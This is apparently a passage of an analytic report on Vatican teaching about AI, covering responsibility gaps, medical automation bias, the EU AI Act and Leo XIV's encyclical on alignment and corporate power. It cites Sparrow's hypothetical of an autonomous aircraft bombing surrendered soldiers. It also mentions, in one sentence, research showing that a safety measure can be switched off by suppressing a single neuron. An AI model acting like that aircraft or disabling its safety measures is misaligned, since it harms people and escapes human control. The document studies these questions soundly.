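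In §75 the Vatican rejects the use of AI to decide who gets treatment "based predominantly on economic measures". It also quotes Francis's warning that systematic errors in medical AI can multiply and produce social inequality. The warning fits the American case well, but the rule about economic measures fits it less well. The health systems were trying to rank patients by medical need, and cost came in only because the program was built to predict it, so an administrator who had read §75 could still have approved the software in good conscience.

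Obermeyer and colleagues later worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. A 2024 federal rule required American health providers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts by May 2025 to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. The rule put part of the responsibility on the hospital that uses the software, as §46 of the note does.

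### The responsibility gap

In the health-care case, people had made an identifiable mistake. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), considered machines that do harm even though nobody has made a mistake. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do, and someone who starts the machine accepts responsibility for that. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

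This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagined an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the company. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and a system that learns by trial and error must make errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

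He also rejected in advance the remedy of having a human expert check every result. He wrote that many of these machines are meant for places where no expert is available, as with a lung-cancer program for remote rural areas. Others work too fast for anyone to supervise, or have information that their operators lack.

Sparrow applied the problem to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could not control what it learned, its commander did not choose the target, and nobody can punish the aircraft. He compared such weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be blamed. He concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because respect for an enemy requires that someone can answer for each death. He expected human approval of each attack to be only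 a temporary solution, because the side that did not wait for approval would fight faster.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worried about the opposite mistake, blaming someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because misleading instruments made them think there was too much water in the system. Newspapers mostly blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters and the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level.

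Elish's more recent example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver was at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If the "human decision-makers" of §44 are only the last people who could have intervened, the Vatican's principle will keep leading to results like this, in which the operator is convicted and the company is not charged.

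The Vatican's best reply is to apply §44 first to whoever decided to deploy the system. Even if nobody can predict what a machine will do, someone chose to use it knowing that. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, similarly propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what autonomous robots do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would assign responsibility within the military chain of command, which is closer to the Vatican's accountability at each stage. Even Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. By the time he spoke to The Irish Times (2023), he thought closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

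This reply justifies a duty to explain, repair and compensate, but not a finding of guilt. A general who formally accepts responsibility for a robot's actions and then goes to prison for something he could not have foreseen still suffers the injustice Sparrow described. The Vatican can accept this limit more easily than a criminal court, because the care for others in §47 does not require anyone to be guilty. If nobody with real control over the system is willing to formally accept responsibility for it, that is a good reason not to deploy it.

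### Whether a human final say protects patients

The Vatican's reply also assumes that the person with the final say can tell when the AI is wrong. Recent medical studies give reasons to doubt this.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot polyps, growths in the bowel. The centres used the AI only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

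The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain part of the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, nearly doubling the number of examinations. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect, and that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

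Other researchers have tested what doctors do when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. The researchers gave one group sound suggestions and planted clinically significant errors in some of the other group's. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but the trial measured how doctors respond to mistakes rather than how often they occur.

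Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong, so these figures do not predict error rates in a real clinic.

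The Vatican asks for transparent algorithms in the same paragraph that warns against dependence (§46), but transparency may not prevent it. According to another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, giving doctors the reasons for an AI's recommendation does not consistently protect them from bad advice and sometimes makes them trust it more. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong support made decisions less accurate than they were without AI.

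These studies show that a doctor's signature on an AI's decision is weak protection if the doctor has lost the skill, or the habit, of disagreeing with it, though none shows that hospitals should let AI decide alone. A hospital that took §44 seriously would have its doctors work regularly without AI and measure how well they did. It would treat any decline as its own failure as well as theirs.

### The EU's division of duties

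The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties more exactly between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias and keep technical records. Under Article 14, they must also design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

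Article 26 partly addresses Elish's worry by requiring that overseers have "authority", so an employer may not assign oversight to someone who has no power to stop the machine. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so responsibility follows control more closely than in the note. The note is broader in other respects. Its §46 also applies to people who use AI privately, whom the Act does not treat as deployers, and no article of the Act requires anything like the care for others in §47.

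Most of these duties do not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as those public authorities use to decide who qualifies for health services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

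The AI Act does not settle who must compensate people harmed by AI. The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Victims will have to rely on national law and on the EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

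## From the note to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, 2025 to December 2026

Antiqua et Nova left questions such as liability to legislators. Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna who wrote the Santa Clara University commentary, thought it left them too much. In May 2025 he regretted that the Vatican had ignored the debate on global regulation of AI, even in the note's paragraphs on war.

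Filipović thought more highly of the note's account of the human person, because it covers the body, experience and relationships as well as reason. But he thought it separated people from technology too sharply. He argued that people's relationships with machines change how they see themselves, and that people can only approach the truth with tools of some kind. An astronomer, for example, knows distant galaxies only through instruments. If Filipović is right, designers should ask which kinds of relationship with AI improve human understanding, as well as whether AI replaces it.

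Thomas Banchoff of Georgetown University, who reviewed the note for Commonweal in 2025, welcomed its sharp distinction between people and machines. He called it an article of faith to believe that brain activity alone produces the mind, or that computers might become conscious, and he considered the Christian view compatible with the best scientific evidence. Compatibility is a weak test, however, and the materialist view may also be compatible with that evidence.

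Banchoff argued that the Vatican underestimated how well AI would simulate people. He expected AI agents with access to someone's messages, purchases and movements to seem like intelligent, caring persons, and some users to treat them as trusted friends. The Vatican had said that AI can simulate empathy but not replicate it. Even if that is true, a lonely teenager can come to depend on the simulation, so Banchoff wanted regulation of its psychological and social effects, especially on the young.

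### What the encyclical keeps

Francis died in April 2025. His successor took the name Leo XIV partly in honour of Leo XIII, and signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*.

The encyclical outranks the note because it is a letter in the pope's own name. *Lumen Gentium*, the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the Church, tells Catholics to judge how firmly a pope means a teaching partly by the kind of document he chooses (§25). Leo also wrote for a wider audience, addressing all Christians and everyone of goodwill (§16). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares his choice of an encyclical to what Francis did for climate change a decade earlier.

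The encyclical builds on the note rather than replacing it. Leo XIV declines to give a full treatment of AI because authoritative ones already exist (§97), and footnote 123 lists Antiqua et Nova first among them. He then cites it on AI's environmental costs (footnote 124), on the worldview built into technology (footnote 126) and on accountability (footnote 127). Later footnotes cite it on work and war.

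Leo keeps human dignity as the measure of progress (§12) and repeats the four meanings of dignity from *Dignitas Infinita* (§52). He also keeps the note's chain of responsibility, asking people to define responsibility clearly "at every stage", from design to the decisions users make with AI (§105).

He defines accountability, which the note did not. It means being able to identify who must explain and justify a decision, monitor it, and if necessary challenge it and repair the harm. Under this definition, the hospitals that used the biased American health-care program would have needed someone who could explain why it predicted costs, and someone obliged to repair the harm to the patients it missed. The hospitals and developers could have used the definition to agree on their respective duties before deploying the program, though it does not determine how to divide the blame between them.

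Leo discusses the simulation of human relationships in §100. He grants that an AI's words of advice or friendship can be helpful, but he worries most that people may gradually stop wanting relationships with one another. This could happen even if every user knew that the friend was a machine, so a label that says "you are talking to an AI" would not be enough to prevent it.

### When good use is not enough

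Leo XIV writes that technology is "not simply a tool" (§92), yet he also calls AI "a valuable tool" in a heading eight paragraphs later. The two statements are compatible because AI is a tool in the sense that it is not a person, but not simply a tool, since people can let its standards determine what matters and its makers build choices into what it measures, ignores and optimises (§104). A speaker at the encyclical's launch made a similar point, saying that today's technologies "carry cultures and bear moral architectures" (Rev's transcript of the event, *Pope Leo XIV on AI*).

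Antiqua et Nova had already denied that technology is neutral and told people to examine the view of the human person built into it. Leo goes further, saying that a system that treats some lives as less worthy, or excludes people with no possibility of appeal, is not "merely a tool 'to be used well'" (§104). Suppose an insurer's program ranks disabled patients last because its makers gave disabled people's lives less value. A conscientious clerk could override individual rankings, but no way of following them would be ethical, so the insurer must redesign the program or stop using it.

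The part about appeals is easy to apply, since an assessor can check whether a city housing office hears them. The part about less worthy lives is harder. Some health systems compare treatments by how many years of healthy life they add. Defenders say this measures the benefit of a treatment, not the worth of a patient, while critics reply that it gives less weight to prolonging a disabled person's life. Leo's test requires an assessor to check whether a system's design treats some lives as less worthy, but it does not settle whether this method does so.

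Leo also calls AI "an environment in which we are immersed" (§110). This partly meets Filipović's objection, because people live inside an environment rather than picking it up when they need it. Antón Barba-Kay thought the encyclical reduced technology to a reflection of its makers, but this description lets Leo reply that an environment can shape the people in it in ways nobody designed.

### Companies, data and hidden workers

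The encyclical's biggest change to the older principles is in how it applies subsidiarity. Pius XI used subsidiarity mainly to protect families and associations from the state. Leo XIV argues that in digital life the highest level of power is the large companies that set the conditions for access, visibility and economic opportunity, not the state (§71).

A school may build its lessons around a company's tutoring program, which the company then changes over the summer. On the older view, the ministry should leave the choice of program to the school. On Leo's view, the company also has duties to the school. It should be open about how the program works, accept independent checks and give the school a way to object (§71). States and international institutions must make rules that secure this (§72). Schools should also help set the standards, not merely check that everyone follows them (§109).

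The comparison between a company and a state is weak because a ministry has a public mandate and a duty to help the school, while a company has customers and owners. Leo avoids giving companies a legitimacy they lack by describing their power as "de facto" (§71) and denying that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern" (§110). But a company has little reason to limit itself, so the principle is useful mainly as a guide for governments on whom to protect. The principle alone will not help the school if the government is weaker than the company or depends on its software.

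Leo bases his treatment of data on the universal destination of goods, the teaching that God gave the earth's goods to everyone and that private property is subordinate to this purpose (§65-66). He extends it to patents, algorithms, platforms, technological infrastructure and data (§67). Because many people contribute to data, he does not want private owners alone to control it, and he suggests managing it "as a common or shared good" (§108).

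Hospitals could do this by placing medical scans in a public trust, where any qualified researcher could use them to train AI. Leo does not say who should run such a trust or whether patients could refuse to take part. Wider access could also conflict with privacy, which he defends in §102. A hospital that took both paragraphs seriously would probably let researchers run their programs where the scans are stored instead of giving them copies.

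Leo also makes solidarity more concrete. The note presents it mostly as an attitude, whereas Leo says it obliges people to recognise "the hidden, often exploited workers" on whom AI systems depend (§109). These include people who label training data or screen violent images. He also asks those who make decisions about AI to consider its effects on all peoples and on future generations (§76). A company could recognise its hidden workers without spending anything on them, but John Paul II's more demanding version of solidarity would also require decent pay and protection.

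### Who chooses an AI's values

Developers use "alignment" to mean making AI act according to the values and intentions people want it to have. Leo XIV argues that this is not enough if only a few people choose the values, because their moral vision will become the "invisible infrastructure" of the systems (§107). He wants open discussion of the ethical frameworks developers use, and shared standards of social justice for judging them.

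Millions of people might ask the same chatbot whether to move an ageing parent into a care home. A well-aligned chatbot would answer honestly and kindly, but also in line with its maker's views on family duty and independence. Without any technical failure, a few of the maker's employees would have influenced families in cultures they know little about.

Umbrello (2026), in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, sets out Leo's reasoning as a formal argument. AI systems inevitably express a moral vision in what they refuse, recommend, classify and optimise. Whoever controls their training decides that vision, so without public deliberation, a small group's morality becomes the default in public life. Umbrello, an ethicist at the University of Turin, replies that alignment is still necessary and proposes adding public deliberation about which values to use.

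He also cites research from AI companies as support. Much of that research concerns technical failures, such as a safety measure that someone can switch off by suppressing a single artificial neuron. It shows that alignment is difficult but adds little to an argument meant to hold even when alignment succeeds.

Competition between AI companies helps people who dislike one chatbot's values only if the alternatives really differ. Even then, a patient or job applicant usually cannot choose which AI a hospital or employer uses.

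Public deliberation can also go wrong, since a majority might want a chatbot that belittles a minority. Leo rules this out because he believes everyone has rights that "no human power can legitimately deny" (§51). Some values are therefore not open to a vote, and someone has to say which. His answer is that reason can discover universal values by examining human nature (§56). People who doubt this may see the Church as one more small group with its own moral vision.

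Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and, according to Fortune (2026), a self-declared atheist, spoke at the encyclical's launch on 25 May 2026 at the Vatican's invitation. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), he does not address §107 directly but grants much of Leo's case. He said that every leading AI company, including his own, has incentives "that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", including commercial pressure, the race to stay at the research frontier, geopolitics, pride and ambition, and that the companies therefore need critics who do not share those incentives. He also said that the question of what character to give an AI belongs more to the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large than to computer science.

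Olah offered dialogue, but Leo asks for more. A critic can tell a company it is wrong, but the company still decides what to do. Leo wants a politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating" (§107). Lvovsky, in *The Encyclical and the Lab*, credits Anthropic with going further than other companies toward what the encyclical asks, partly because it has published the values it wants its Claude models to follow. Publication lets outsiders discuss those values, which is one of Leo's conditions. But Lvovsky also reports that Anthropic had committed to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate, and that in February 2026 it made this commitment non-binding. If the company alone can change such a promise, the public has no real share in the decision.

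The two men also differed on what AI is. Leo writes that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" (§99). Olah said that his team had found internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he did not know what this meant. Both could be right, since a state can function like fear without being felt. But Leo also admits that the internal representations and processes of these systems are still unknown (§98), so he cannot base his denial on what researchers have found inside them. He needs the note's arguments about souls and living bodies.

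Leo XIV did not discuss this disagreement in his address in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He thanked Olah and accepted his invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak". He said that the Church had no technical answers and did not want to displace the experts.

### From principles to institutions

The Vatican began with its own offices. The day after Leo signed the encyclical, he approved a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions, which take turns coordinating it, according to a commentary by the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro. The commentary exaggerates in calling the Church the first major institution to offer ethical guidance for the AI era, since UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The commission has no authority over companies or other states, but it could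 help the Vatican meet the encyclical's demand that the Church apply its social principles "within its own structures" (§86), for example by publishing which decisions Church offices may make with AI.

In August 2026 Leo told Catholic politicians that their theme, human dignity and AI, was "one of the defining questions of our age" (*To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, 2026).

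He was more specific on 30 October, when he met AI researchers and members of the new commission. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, the Pontifical Academy for Life had organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute. The institute's chairman, the physicist Max Tegmark, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell took part.

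Leo XIV's address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), makes five points. He began by saying that AI's future is not fixed and that people can guide, change or refuse its applications. He added that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control. This position goes further than telling people to use AI well, because it allows a society to decline a technology that works.

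His second point was that machines are tools, not persons. He opposed giving them rights or legal personhood because someone harmed by an AI could face "a faceless entity" while the people responsible disappeared from view. The danger is real if a company could transfer its liability to a program that owns nothing. But the objection does not apply to every kind of protection. Laws against cruelty protect animals without making a dog liable for its owner's negligence, and a similar law for AI need not excuse its maker. To reject that kind of law, Leo would have to rely on his claim that AI feels nothing.

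Leo then said that people must never delegate certain decisions, such as placing someone on a target list or in a border-control database. In the next sentence he asked for "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. A ban on delegation requires an officer to make the decision, while a rule of oversight could let a machine make it as the officer watched and stepped in when necessary. The words "effective" and "informed" at least exclude an officer who approves every name on a list without checking it. Leo also encouraged governments due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons.

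After calling for a fair distribution of AI's benefits, Leo said that many of the right principles are already known, and that perhaps the most urgent challenge is to build institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and contest decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. Filipović had found this political side missing from the note. Leo still did not say whether existing bodies could do this, or how a new one would bind a government that refused to join.

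The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who attended, endorsed all five points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026) and called Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders". Marcus and Russell already thought the industry was on the wrong path, so this approval does not show that Leo has persuaded the companies.

On 2 December Leo received Nobel Peace Prize laureates who were meeting in Rome to discuss nuclear weapons, the climate and AI. OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes ‘an instrument’* (2026) reports that he asked them to keep working "so that artificial intelligence may become an instrument of peace". The day before, Joseph Gerson of the International Peace Bureau, which won the prize in 1910, had cited experts who put the risk of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%. Gerson also feared that nuclear powers would make fatal miscalculations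 as they adopted AI in their military operations, and called the encyclical "perhaps the most valuable warning". The encyclical does not discuss superintelligence, so it offers little help in judging the 20% figure. Leo's call to free AI from the race for geopolitical dominance (§110) is more relevant to Gerson's fear about nuclear powers.
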